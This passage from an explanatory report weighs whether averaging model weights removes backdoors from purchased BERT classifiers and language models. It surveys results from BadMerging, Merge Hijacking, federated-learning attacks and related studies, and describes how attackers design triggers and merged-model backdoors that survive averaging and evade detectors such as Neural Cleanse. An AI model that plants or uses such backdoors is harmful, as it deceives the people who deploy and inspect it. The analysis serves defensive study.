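The company's position is different because its reference model learned from public film reviews and the supplier's model learned from customer reviews. Arora and colleagues tested a similar situation with BERT, keeping the backdoored SST-2 models but using clean reference models trained for sentiment on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews of local businesses and Amazon product reviews. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column is the mean of the other five.

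| Reference models | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 37.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 | 37.7 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.9 | 30.9 |
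| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 25.6 |
| None (clean SST-2 model, the floor) | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 18.4 |

With the IMDB model as the only reference, averaging did essentially nothing against BadNet or InsertSent, even though it halved the backdoor vector. Clean accuracy was over 91%. This result should worry the company most, because its own reference model was also trained on film reviews.

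IMDB was the worst reference, which is surprising because it consists of film reviews, as SST-2 does. Amazon product reviews did nearly as well overall as a clean model from SST-2, which left a mean of 51.3%, and did better against InsertSent and BITE.

The amount of training may explain it better. The standard IMDB training set is much smaller than the Yelp and Amazon ones, so the IMDB model may have moved less far from the base model. A reference dilutes the backdoor and also raises the score of the correct label, which the trigger's remaining effect has to overcome. A reference that has barely moved from BERT adds little to that score, so the average has roughly half the trigger's effect and half the skill at the task, and the trigger still determines the prediction. The paper doesn't test this, and IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, which could also matter.

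Each additional reference model in the table lowered the success rate of every attack, even the IMDB model, which was nearly useless as the only reference. Adding it to the Yelp model cut BadNet's success rate from 84.8% to 53.8%. With three references, a quarter of the backdoor vector remained, and BadNet and InsertSent were within five points of the floor. Syntactic and LWS were still 13 and 15 points above it, so these attacks appear to fade more gradually as the backdoor's share shrinks. The average of all four models classified about 91% of ordinary reviews correctly, a point or two less than the backdoored models alone.

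Li and colleagues found an even sharper drop when they went from averaging two models to three. They averaged three RoBERTa-large classifiers, all trained on SST-2 and each with a different backdoor. BadNet succeeded 5.9% to 10.8% of the time, depending on the other two models, compared with 39.3% when its model was averaged with one clean reference. The BadNet model's share of the average had fallen only from a half to a third, so this attack's success rate evidently drops most steeply around those shares.

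Someone who wants more models to average with will probably look on a public platform. Arora and colleagues tried this with eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, all built on the same version of BERT, without knowing how they had been trained. Their names suggest that some were trained on tweets and one on poems. The researchers averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs from the eight. The averaged models had attack success rates well below those of the backdoored models, and against BITE the rates were nearly as low as the floor. This test is the closest to what a small company could do in practice, but the method works only if the downloaded models don't contain the same backdoor.

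### Training length and the amount of poison

A supplier may train its model for longer than the buyer trained the reference. Arora and colleagues tested this by training clean and backdoored models for three, six and nine epochs, then averaging each clean model with each backdoored one. Averaging worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer. Averaging a nine-epoch backdoored model with a three-epoch clean one left an attack success rate of 67.3%, far higher than any other combination.

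This is plausible because longer training tends to move a model further from its base, so the backdoored model's changes may outweigh the clean model's even in an equal average. The company has both sets of weights and Google's originals, so it could get some idea of the imbalance by measuring how far each classifier has moved. Distance is only a rough guide to training length, since the learning rate also affects it. If the supplier's model has moved much further, the company could train its own model for longer, but this remedy is untested.

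The imbalance mattered less with six models. Choosing one of three training lengths for each model gives 729 combinations, and the researchers tested 200 of these, picked at random. The attack success rates varied somewhat but stayed very low.

The share of poisoned training data had little effect on the attacker's success rate after averaging. For LWS on SST-2, raising that share from 1% to 20% increased the success rate from 81.2% to 97.9% before averaging, but only from 26.8% to 32.0% after averaging six models. BadNet's success rate after averaging stayed between 12.7% and 13.7%. A supplier's assurance that at most 1% of its data could have been tampered with would therefore hardly change what the buyer should expect from averaging.

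### Tampering with the weights directly

Arora and colleagues also tested one attack that alters the weights directly, RIPPLEs (Kurita et al., 2020), which gives a pretrained model a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning on clean data. They poisoned BERT with Amazon, IMDB or Yelp reviews, fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 reviews, and averaged the result with the models that carried the other backdoors. They report that averaging neutralised the attack.

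The test is useful but narrow. It again used many models, and those averaged with the suspect one had started from an untampered BERT. It therefore doesn't show what would happen with only one clean reference, or with a reference built from the same tampered base model. Arora and colleagues didn't test attacks that edit a finished model, such as BadEdit, and they say weight poisoning needs more research.

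### Language models that write text

Arora and colleagues report three tests on models that generate text. In each, they averaged the suspect model with one clean model. The results were much better than for BERT.

In one case, an attacker poisoned a model's instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow written requests. A trigger phrase then made the model judge negative or toxic text as positive. Averaging cut the attack success rate from 92% to 18%, with a floor of 15%.

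Another test used backdoored models from a 2023 competition on detecting such tampering. When given a trigger, these models wrote a harmful text that the attacker had chosen. Averaging reduced the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the clean model never produced the text. The rate after averaging was the same for all three methods the researchers tried for choosing the next word, which ranged from always taking the most probable word to sampling at random among likely ones.

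The remaining attack, which made a model mention McDonald's in its answers, was a weak test of averaging because it worked in only 3.4% of answers beforehand. Averaging reduced that to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the clean model.

The large drop in the competition models may be due to the length of the output. An attack on a classifier needs only one wrong choice to succeed, but a model that writes a fixed text has to choose the right word many times in a row. If averaging lowers the chance of each word even moderately, the full text becomes much less likely. At 90% per word, for example, the model would produce a 20-word text in full only 12% of the time. This wouldn't explain the sentiment result, where the output is a simple judgement.

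These tests cover only a handful of models that other researchers had already backdoored, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs. The averaged competition model also did worse than the clean model on four standard tests of language and reasoning, though it did better than the backdoored one.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
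| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 56.4% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.5% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 61.8% | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 57.0% | 45.3% | 53.0% |

The clean model scored best on every test and had no backdoor, so anyone who owned it would have had no reason to average it with the suspect one. The experiment shows that averaging can weaken this kind of backdoor, but not that a buyer would benefit from averaging.

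Arora and colleagues also used two larger language models as classifiers, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. After averaging six models, BadNet's success rate on SST-2 was 7.0% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Mistral, below the 12.7% for BERT. The six-model result therefore doesn't seem to be limited to small networks, at least up to this size.

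A brief search found no 2026 test of plain averaging against ordinary backdoors in today's larger language models. Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they point out that backdoors in generative models work quite differently.

### Predicting the result for a particular purchase

The number of reference models is the best-supported predictor of how well averaging works. Adding more of them lowered the attack success rate in every comparison on SST-2, with both BERT and RoBERTa-large, whether the added models were clean or had unrelated backdoors. More elaborate ways of averaging made almost no difference by comparison. On SST-2, Arora and colleagues also tried Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model, and TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts between models. Plain averaging, Fisher merging and TIES left mean attack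 success rates between 22.8% and 23.5%.

The evidence is mixed on how similar the two models must be. They have to do the same task with the same labels. Beyond that, a clean model trained on the same dataset worked only slightly better than one trained on Amazon reviews, but far better than one trained on IMDB. How long each model was trained relative to the other could explain some of this. That explanation fits the arithmetic of averaging, but the direct evidence for it comes from a single set of experiments with BERT.

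The trigger matters at least as much, and its effect depends on the task, since the results for InsertSent and LWS reverse between film reviews and news. The company can choose how many references to use and how long to train its own, but it knows nothing about the trigger, so it can't tell which measured result applies to its model. With one clean BERT reference trained on a different set of reviews, as the engineer proposes, attack success rates ranged from 23.9% to 99.5%.

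## What makes a reference model clean enough

In most of these experiments, the researchers had trained the reference model and knew it had no backdoor, but a buyer rarely knows that much. People who call a reference model clean may mean that it lacks the suspect model's backdoor, that it has no backdoor at all, that its origin is documented, or that its origin is independent of the suspect model's. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others.

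### A reference with a different backdoor

In theory, the reference models need to meet only the first and least demanding standard. The formula leaves 1/n of the backdoor vector as long as they add nothing in the same direction. Arora and colleagues therefore accept compromised references, provided they are "backdoored by other patterns". They point out that averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model with one clean one. But that comparison changes both whether the references are clean and how many there are, from one to four.

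Li and colleagues averaged each suspect RoBERTa-large classifier with a single RoBERTa-large reference, which was either clean or had a different backdoor. The table gives the attack success rates on SST-2 in percent.

| Attack measured | Clean reference | BadNet reference | InsertSent reference | LWS reference | Syntactic reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.3 | – | 56.3 | 74.0 | 63.9 |
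| InsertSent | 5.5 | 7.4 | – | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| LWS | 43.3 | 50.3 | 43.3 | – | 60.5 |
| Syntactic | 24.9 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 41.7 | – |

A backdoored reference never did better than the clean one here, and across all three of the paper's text datasets it did worse in 31 of 36 comparisons. The attacks on each dataset all targeted the same label, so their backdoor vectors may partly overlap. *Backdoor Vectors* describes attacks on image classifiers reinforcing one another in this way, and adds that the effect can be one-sided, with one backdoor strengthening another without being strengthened itself.

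The average also takes on the reference's own backdoor. In the average of the BadNet and LWS models, the BadNet attack worked 74.0% of the time and the LWS attack 50.3%, so a buyer who used this average would have a model that responds to both attackers' triggers.

Using more reference models can make up for backdoors in the references themselves. In the three-model averages, two references with different backdoors weakened BadNet far more than a single clean reference did. So Arora and colleagues' claim looks sound for a buyer who has several references with unrelated backdoors, but it's poor advice for a buyer with only one reference.

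It isn't always obvious what counts as a different backdoor. Li and colleagues averaged two models that both used the rare letter strings from BadNet as triggers, one backdoored to classify triggered reviews as negative and the other as positive. The backdoors didn't cancel out, and the averaged model classified most triggered reviews as negative, whatever their true sentiment. It misclassified 78.0% of the triggered positive reviews but only 2.4% of the triggered negative ones.

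The 78.0% is about twice the rate with a clean reference, even though the second model's backdoor pushed towards the opposite label, so the two effects can't simply have added together. Perhaps both models had learned to detect the letter strings, and averaging preserved that detection while one model's response outweighed the other's. Nobody has tested this, but a reference that responds to the same trigger is evidently a bad choice, even if it responds in the opposite way.

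### Two models with the same backdoor

If k of the n models have the same backdoor vector, the average keeps k/n of it. Li and colleagues tested this by averaging four models, two with one backdoor and two with another. When the backdoors were BadNet and InsertSent, BadNet succeeded 56.3% of the time and InsertSent 7.4%, the same as when they averaged one model of each kind. The other two combinations also had the same attack success rates as their two-model averages.

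Such an exact match suggests that each pair was one set of weights used twice, which would make the averages identical because (S₁ + S₁ + S₂ + S₂)/4 equals (S₁ + S₂)/2. Two separately trained models with the same trigger might behave a little differently. Still, averaging these four models worked much worse against BadNet than averaging three models that each had a different backdoor.

A buyer who collects reference models should count separate origins rather than files. Zhu and colleagues note that people on open platforms often download models, fine-tune them and upload them again, so two classifiers with different names may descend from the same backdoored model. Honest developers can also end up with the same backdoor by training on the same poisoned public dataset.

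### Clean on paper and clean in tests

Documentation helps a buyer find shared ancestors of this kind, but it doesn't establish that a model is clean. The company's staff can list every step they took to make their own reference model, from downloading BERT from Google to choosing a set of public film reviews and training for three epochs. If a stranger had slipped a few hundred poisoned reviews into that dataset, the record would still be accurate, but the model could have a backdoor. By contrast, the eight Hugging Face classifiers that Arora and colleagues tried as references weakened the backdoors even though outsiders didn't know how the developers had trained them.

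The strictest standard is that the reference has no backdoor, but even a model that seems to meet it in every test can be unsafe to merge. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, an attack in which several models appear harmless separately but have a backdoor once merged. The attack success rates were no better than random guessing before merging and nearly 100% afterwards. This was true of image classifiers, BERT models and large language models, on 12 datasets in all, and even the detectors with the most information failed to flag the separate models.

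Passing an inspection therefore doesn't guarantee that the merged model will be clean, so the company has to test that model too. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* likewise recommends that developers check for backdoors and try to remove them both before and after merging.

### What every model inherits from the base

The remaining standard, an independent origin, runs into a limit that follows from the way averages work. An equal average keeps the shared base model B in full, and unequal shares don't change that. If the buyer has n models with task vectors rᵢ and shares aᵢ, and the shares add up to 1, the average is

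a₁(B + r₁) + … + aₙ(B + rₙ) = (a₁ + … + aₙ)B + a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ = B + a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ.

Now suppose that an attacker tampered with the base model before anyone fine-tuned it. Write B = B₀ + u, where B₀ is the base model as honest pretraining would have left it and u is the attacker's change. The average becomes

B₀ + u + a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ.

The coefficient of u is 1 no matter how many models the buyer adds or how unequal their shares are. An equal average with 99 clean references would keep only a hundredth of a backdoor that the supplier added during fine-tuning, but all of u. Task arithmetic has the same limit because it adds task vectors to the full base model.

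Fine-tuning may erase some of the planted change u. If a fraction fᵢ of u survives in model i, the average keeps a fraction a₁f₁ + … + aₙfₙ, which is the weighted mean of the separate fractions. If nine-tenths survives in each model, nine-tenths survives in the average, however many models the buyer averages.

This proves only that the planted change stays in the weights, but the trigger would probably still work too. If all the models still react to the trigger in the same way, cross-task linearity suggests that the averaged model will too. Li and colleagues see an advantage in averaging because it preserves what the pretrained layers compute, but it would preserve a backdoor in those layers just as well.

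The closest experiment is in *Backdoor Vectors*, which merged only clean image classifiers. Patches optimised against the CLIP base model, which exploit its inherent triggers, still worked after several of these classifiers were merged, while ordinary fixed patches had no effect. Nobody had planted those weaknesses, so this is only indirect evidence about planted ones. Arora and colleagues' test of RIPPLEs doesn't show what happens when the models share a planted backdoor either, because only one model in their average came from a tampered base.

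That test does show a case where averaging can help. If the supplier started from a tampered copy of BERT and the company from Google's original, u is in only one of the two models and averaging halves it. The company should download the base model from Google rather than accept a copy from the supplier. If the backdoor were in Google's own release, both models would have it. Zhang and colleagues assume that official releases from companies such as Google and Microsoft are clean, which may be reasonable but depends entirely on trusting the publisher.

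To dilute a backdoor in the base, the buyer would need a reference with a different base. But Li and Shen found that plain averages of separately pretrained models can do about as badly as random guessing. The common base that makes averaging possible also stops the two models from being fully independent. Aligning the models first might make averaging work in some cases, but Li and Shen studied accuracy and loss on ordinary data, so whether it would disable a planted backdoor is an open question. In practice, the buyer can make only the fine-tuning independent, by using different staff and data from the supplier's.

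### The buyer's dilemma

A reference model also has to be good at the task. A poor one does less to outweigh what is left of the backdoor, and the average loses more of the skill that the company wanted to buy. But if the reference model is very good, the company hardly needs the supplier's model.

Zhang and colleagues repaired backdoored BERT models and also measured how well BERT would do if the buyer bought nothing and fine-tuned it directly on the small clean dataset. Comparing the two gives an idea of how strong this conflict is. The table shows their results for one attack, a trigger sentence in a model for QNLI, as the number of clean examples increased.

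| Clean examples | Buyer's own model, accuracy | Repaired purchase, accuracy | Gain from the purchase | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 84.3% | 34.3 points | 86.0% |
| 128 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 15.2 points | 77.2% |
| 256 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 11.8 points | 60.7% |
| 512 | 75.2% | 80.3% | 5.1 points | 21.9% |

With 64 examples, the buyer's own model does no better than chance, so the purchased model is very valuable, but its backdoor still works most of the time after the repair. With 512 examples, the repair is much more effective, but the purchased model adds only about five points of accuracy. The attack success rate also fell steadily on QQP, a dataset of paired questions, from 88.7% to 37.8%.

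These results come from a more elaborate method than averaging, and the researchers chose difficult cases for this comparison. They also adjusted the mixture until accuracy passed 80%, which partly explains why the repaired model's accuracy barely changed. The dilemma was much milder on SST-2, where 64 examples were enough to disable most of the backdoors and the repaired models still beat the buyer's own model by about 13 points. So buying a model can be worthwhile for someone with little data and an easy task, at least if they can also fine-tune the result.

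The company can find out which side of the dilemma it is on without knowing any triggers. It should label some of its own customer reviews and use them to compare the accuracy of its reference model with that of the average that includes the suspect model. If it has several references, it should use their average in place of the single reference model. Leaving the suspect model out removes its backdoor vector completely, so including it is worth the risk only if accuracy clearly improves.

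Published tests of averaging seldom report how well the clean models perform without the suspect one. Arora and colleagues, for example, don't report how their clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models would have done on SST-2 without the backdoored model. If those three would have scored close to the 91% that all four reached together, including the backdoored model added risk without improving performance.

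### The references a buyer can get

The base model is free and easy to obtain, but it hasn't learned to classify reviews, so averaging with it weakens the supplier's skill and the backdoor equally. Zhang and colleagues suppressed a trigger word on SST-2 by keeping about 30% of the backdoored model's weights and taking the rest from BERT, but accuracy dropped sharply until they fine-tuned the mixture. In a harder case on QNLI, with 64 clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 70% for every mixture they tried, even after fine-tuning. The base model is therefore a useful reference mainly for a buyer who has clean data and can fine-tune the mixture.

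An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the suspect model saved partway through training, is likely to average well with the final version, but it helps only if the supplier saved it before the attack. If the poisoned examples were in the data from the start, the checkpoint already contains part of the backdoor. If it has 80% of the final backdoor vector, for example, the average keeps 90%. The buyer also has to trust the supplier about when the checkpoint was saved. A checkpoint makes more sense when the buyer knows roughly when the compromise happened, such as when someone broke into the supplier's account between two releases.

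The company already has an in-house fine-tune, for which it controls the data, the staff and the source of the base model. However, this model lacks skill. Labelling more customer reviews would improve the model, but would also make the purchase less necessary.

Another vendor's model may have the missing skill, since it could have been trained on customer reviews similar to the company's own. It is also the hardest to vouch for, because it may have its own backdoor, or the same one if both vendors used the same poisoned dataset. The average of two bought models could still respond to both vendors' triggers. The company would do better to use the other vendor's model as a second reference alongside the in-house model. If a backdoor is in only one of the three models, its share of the average then falls to a third.

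## Attackers who expect averaging

Most of the attackers so far did not expect averaging, but a security claim has to hold against someone who knows the defence. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after the Dutch linguist who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle matters more for a public cleaning procedure than for most defences, because if buyers and certifiers made averaging a standard step, they would have to publish the details, and dishonest suppliers could read them.

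The supplier could also test the defence more easily than the buyer. It knows the trigger, so it can average its model with clean models of its own and measure how often the attack still works. The company with the review classifier can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

### One participant among thousands

This problem first came up in federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, such as people's phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes. In the simplest version, a round with m participants turns the current model G into

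G + (1/m)(d₁ + … + dₘ),

where dᵢ is the change from participant i. One participant's backdoor therefore shrinks to 1/m of its size, just as a supplier's shrinks to 1/n in an average of n models.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that earlier backdoor attacks failed when the server averaged the attacker's model with hundreds or thousands of honest ones. But averaging shrinks each participant's change by a predictable factor, and the basic scheme doesn't limit the size of a change, so a malicious participant who expects averaging can submit a change large enough to survive it. In the experiments, one participant could give the joint model 100% accuracy on the attacker's task in a single round. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them reached 50% accuracy, while an attacker who could only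 poison the training data needed to control 400.

The company has two advantages over the server. Federated learning often uses encryption that hides individual changes from the server, whereas the company has the supplier's weights and can measure how far they have moved from Google's BERT. The supplier's model also must classify reviews accurately or nobody will buy it, whereas nobody uses a phone's contribution on its own. A crudely enlarged backdoor might fail either check. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected such checks and trained malicious models that evaded detectors based on weights, accuracy on the main task, or how closely a contribution matched the direction of the joint model.

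Limiting each participant's influence weakened the attack somewhat but made the joint model less accurate. Later defences offer mathematical guarantees, but only against attackers within stated limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of distributed backdoor attacks, lists two such defences, CRFL and FLIP. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite, confirmed that older methods still work well enough under some conditions but exposed failures in newer defences, especially when attackers adapted their triggers. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, using attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence. Most failed with only one or two malicious participants out of 20. People who work on federated learning evidently don't count on averaging for protection, since all these defences exist to protect the averaging step.

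### BadMerging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who supplies one finished model to someone who merges several. The models were image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP. Five clean models each handled one task, classifying cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs or pets. The attacker supplied a sixth, trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, which each have 100 classes. The attacker knew the CLIP base model but not the other five models, the merging method or the weight each model would get.

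Four existing attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time before merging. When Zhang and colleagues merged the models with five methods, the success rates fell below 30% in every case and below 6% in most. (Their introduction puts the limit at 20%, but their results include rates of 20.9%, 25.1% and 28.3%.) But BadMerging, the attack they designed for this setting, succeeded at least 96.7% of the time with all five methods. Including the malicious model also barely reduced accuracy. With task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 76.4% across the six tasks, compared with 76.5% when all six models were clean.

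Zhang and colleagues examined the merged model's internal values for triggered images to see why the older attacks failed. When the malicious model had full weight, these images formed a tight cluster that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class. As the weight fell, the images moved back towards their correct classes. BadMerging uses a trigger that pushes images towards the attacker's class even in the unmodified base model, and malicious fine-tuning then strengthens the effect. The trigger therefore works to some extent whether the malicious model has a large or small weight in the merge.

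The invented example with four reviews, in which the attack succeeded if p/n exceeded the review's margin m, makes the difference clear. Suppose the trigger also exploits a weakness in the base model worth q points. Averaging keeps the base model in full, so if the reference models do nothing to correct the weakness, the attack succeeds when

q + p/n > m.

With p = 10, q = 3 and margins of 2, 4, 6 and 8, five reference models leave 4.7 points, which is enough to flip two of the four reviews. Without the weakness, the same five models would have stopped the attack. A thousand reference models would still leave just over 3 points, enough to flip the review with a margin of 2.

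A supplier can also attack a task that somebody else's model performs. In one test, the attacker contributed a general object classifier and made the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs, although the traffic-sign model came from an honest contributor. This worked 93% to 99% of the time. This attack should concern anyone who merges specialist models from several sources, but it doesn't affect the company, whose two models do the same job.

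Zhang and colleagues also tested simple averages of models trained for the same task, which is closer to the engineer's plan. As they averaged more models, the older attacks' success rates quickly dropped to zero, while BadMerging's stayed above 90%.

They then tried four existing defences on the merged models:

- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and raises an alarm if one class stands out. The backdoored models scored between 0.89 and 1.78, below the alarm level of 2. Two clean models scored 0.89 and 1.48, so the scores hardly separate the groups.
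- MM-BD looks for statistical oddities in the model's classification margins. It also raised no alarm.
- Fine-pruning removes units that seem unimportant for ordinary inputs. By the time accuracy on the attacker's task had fallen below 50%, the attack success rate had dropped by only about 11% on CIFAR-100 and 0.7% on ImageNet-100.
- Scale-Up screens inputs while the model is in use. It let through about 43.5% of triggered images on average, even at a setting that also rejected a tenth of clean ones.

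Scale-Up stopped more than half of the triggered images, so it might be useful to someone who can tolerate many false alarms. None of the four would justify claiming that the model is clean.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

BadMerging exploits an inherent trigger, which can work without any malicious model. *Backdoor Vectors* found this in merges of only clean models. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by merging the five clean specialist models without the attacker's model and testing a patch optimised against CLIP. The patch succeeded on 96% to 98% of CIFAR-100 images.

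However, none of those five models had been trained on CIFAR-100, and training on the target task makes the patch much less effective. When the attacker targeted the car task, which one of the five had learned, the patch succeeded only 49% to 64% of the time. It succeeded 0.45% of the time on a single model fine-tuned for CIFAR-100 without a planted backdoor, and 5.8% of the time on one fine-tuned for ImageNet-100. *Backdoor Vectors* similarly reports that inherent triggers weaken as more clean models for the same task are added to the merge, but not when the models do different tasks.

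This is fairly good news for the company, because both of its classifiers have learned to sort reviews. But merging can undo the protection that fine-tuning provides. When Zhang and colleagues merged the CIFAR-100 model without a planted backdoor with the five specialists, the patch's success rate rose from 0.45% to between 11% and 52%, depending on the merging method. Merging probably dilutes the fine-tuning that had suppressed the weakness. A buyer who averages a model with its own base, or with models for unrelated tasks, could make an inherent trigger more effective.

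Whether an inherent trigger counts as a backdoor is debatable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish backdoors, which shift the boundaries between a model's classes during training, from adversarial examples, which exploit existing boundaries. By this distinction, a patch that works on clean models is an adversarial example. BadMerging combines the two, since the attacker finds a patch that exploits the base model and then trains the supplied model to respond to it.

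Inherent triggers also create a problem for defining removal as a return to the clean-model floor. If a patch succeeds 96% of the time on a clean merged model, the floor is 96%, and a suspect model could count as free of the backdoor while the attacker's patch worked on nearly every image. Even an accurate certificate that nobody had tampered with the model might offer no protection against someone with the patch.

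The cause matters for deciding what to do next. If the weakness comes from BERT itself, the company's own classifier may have it too, and rejecting the supplier's model won't remove it. If the supplier strengthened the weakness, rejecting the model at least removes the supplier's contribution. The classifier's wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### One backdoored model and nine clean ones

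Pawlak and colleagues combined one backdoored CLIP classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, which are much better conditions for averaging than the company could provide. The table gives attack success rates for two attacks and a strengthened version of each.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fixed patch, strengthened | 12.2% | 29.5% |
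| BadMerging | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2% | 99.99% |

The strengthened version, called a sparse backdoor vector, combines several versions of an attack and keeps the changes common to them. These changes seem to hold up better when clean models dilute them. Simply averaging the versions barely helped the attacker, giving BadMerging a success rate of 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

Averaging with nine clean references stopped the ordinary patch almost completely but did almost nothing against the strongest attack. Accuracy does not reveal this difference. On CIFAR-100, the average of ten clean models classified 89.70% of ordinary images correctly, and the average containing the strongest attack classified 89.69%.

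BadMerging's 27.3% on CIFAR-100 is hard to reconcile with the rates above 90% that Zhang and colleagues found for simple averages. The 27.3% is Pawlak and colleagues' mean over five target classes, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the choice of class may explain some of the gap. The two teams may also have prepared their patches differently. Whatever the reason, a buyer shouldn't treat 27.3% as an upper limit for this attack.

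The strengthened version of the ordinary patch can also survive merging, even though the patch doesn't exploit an inherent weakness. When Pawlak and colleagues merged six models for the same task and gave the backdoored one a weight of 0.2, the strengthened patch succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets. Repairing the weaknesses in a base model would therefore not be enough to make averaging safe.

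Pawlak and colleagues argue that these results should change how we view Arora and colleagues' "free lunch", and they propose a defence that subtracts a backdoor vector. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also suggest a legitimate use for such attacks. A vendor could plant a durable backdoor as a watermark, to prove later that someone had merged its model into another. So even a supplier with no hostile intentions may have a reason to sell a model whose backdoor survives averaging.

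### Language models

Most of this research is on image classifiers, but *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacked merged language models. The main test merged three versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The first identified pairs of sentences with the same meaning, the second identified sentences that answered a given question, and the third detected hate speech in tweets. The first version was malicious, and its trigger was the rare string "MG". The attack counted as successful if the merged model replied with a fixed word the attacker had chosen.

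Merging reduced the success rate of the ordinary BadNets attack from 100% to 0%, so averaging's good results against ordinary backdoors seem to extend to this kind of model. BadMerging's success rate was 0% even before merging because, according to Yuan and colleagues, its training method doesn't suit the architecture. Their own attack succeeded 91.8% to 100% of the time across the three tasks and four merging methods.

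They also tested LoBAM, an older attack that amplifies the backdoor. At a moderate strength, it almost never worked after merging. At a higher strength, it succeeded every time, but the malicious model scored 0% on its own task, so anyone who tested it would have rejected it. Yuan and colleagues' malicious model avoided this problem, scoring 80.8% on its own task before merging, the same as the clean version. After merging, the score on that task was about three points lower than in a clean merge, and scores on the other two tasks hardly changed.

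The attack still succeeded 100% of the time when six models were merged. Giving the malicious model a very small weight weakened the attack, but it also reduced accuracy on that model's task to nearly random guessing. A weight of 0.2 was already enough for a high success rate. The buyer therefore can't rely on lowering the weight of the supplier's model to remove the backdoor and keep the useful skill.

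The defences that Yuan and colleagues tried also fell short. Rewording every input with another language model cut the attack's success rate to about 40%, presumably because the rewording often dropped the trigger. Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples left the rate at 100%, with or without pruning. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious output with that of a reference model, stopped the fixed reply completely, but accuracy on the hate-speech task fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attacker wanted a wrong label instead of a fixed reply, the attack still worked about 70% of the time with CleanGen. An attacker targeting the company's review classifier would also want a wrong label.

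The three models in the main test each performed a different task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work when models for the same task are averaged. The merging-conditional attack from 2026 is also aimed at large language models and is designed to undo their safety training.

### How much this applies to the company

These attackers needed to know the base model, but that requirement hardly protects the buyer. Models that don't share a base usually can't be averaged, and the supplier knows which base it used because it did the fine-tuning. Pawlak and colleagues treat open access to the base model as a built-in feature of merging. The buyer could keep secret its reference model, the number of references and their weights, but BadMerging worked without this information. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the other models' task vectors, the attack's success rate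 on CIFAR-100 rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

A stronger objection is that most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Pawlak and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and BadMerging's failure on Llama shows that an attack can depend heavily on the type of model. An attacker can also adjust the pixels of a patch very finely, whereas a text trigger must be made of words or characters. Inherent triggers may therefore be harder to find in BERT, or easier for a person to notice in a review. None of the tests in *BadMerging*, *Backdoor Vectors* or *Merge Hijacking* averaged a specially prepared BERT classifier with one clean reference, so the success rate for the company's exact case is unknown.

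The company's plan still gives an attacker one advantage, because the supplier's model would make up half of the average, compared with a tenth in the test with nine clean models. An attack that survives at a tenth should normally survive at a half.

The attackers in these three papers controlled the whole training process of the model they supplied. Someone who slips a few hundred poisoned documents into an honest supplier's data has much less control over the resulting weights. The gap between eight and 400 compromised participants in federated learning suggests how much that control matters. Averaging may help against poison that an honest supplier doesn't know about, especially with several reference models, but a dishonest supplier could prepare for it. The company can't tell from the model it receives whether its supplier is honest.

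## Other ways of combining models to disable a backdoor

Plain averaging weakens both the backdoor and the skill the model was bought for. Researchers have since proposed more selective ways to combine models, which try to disable the backdoor while keeping the skill.

### TIES and DARE

Engineers designed earlier selective merging methods to preserve skills rather than to remove backdoors. TIES drops the small changes in each task vector. For each remaining parameter, it checks whether the models' combined change is an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE drops a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Another method, such as TIES, then merges the models.

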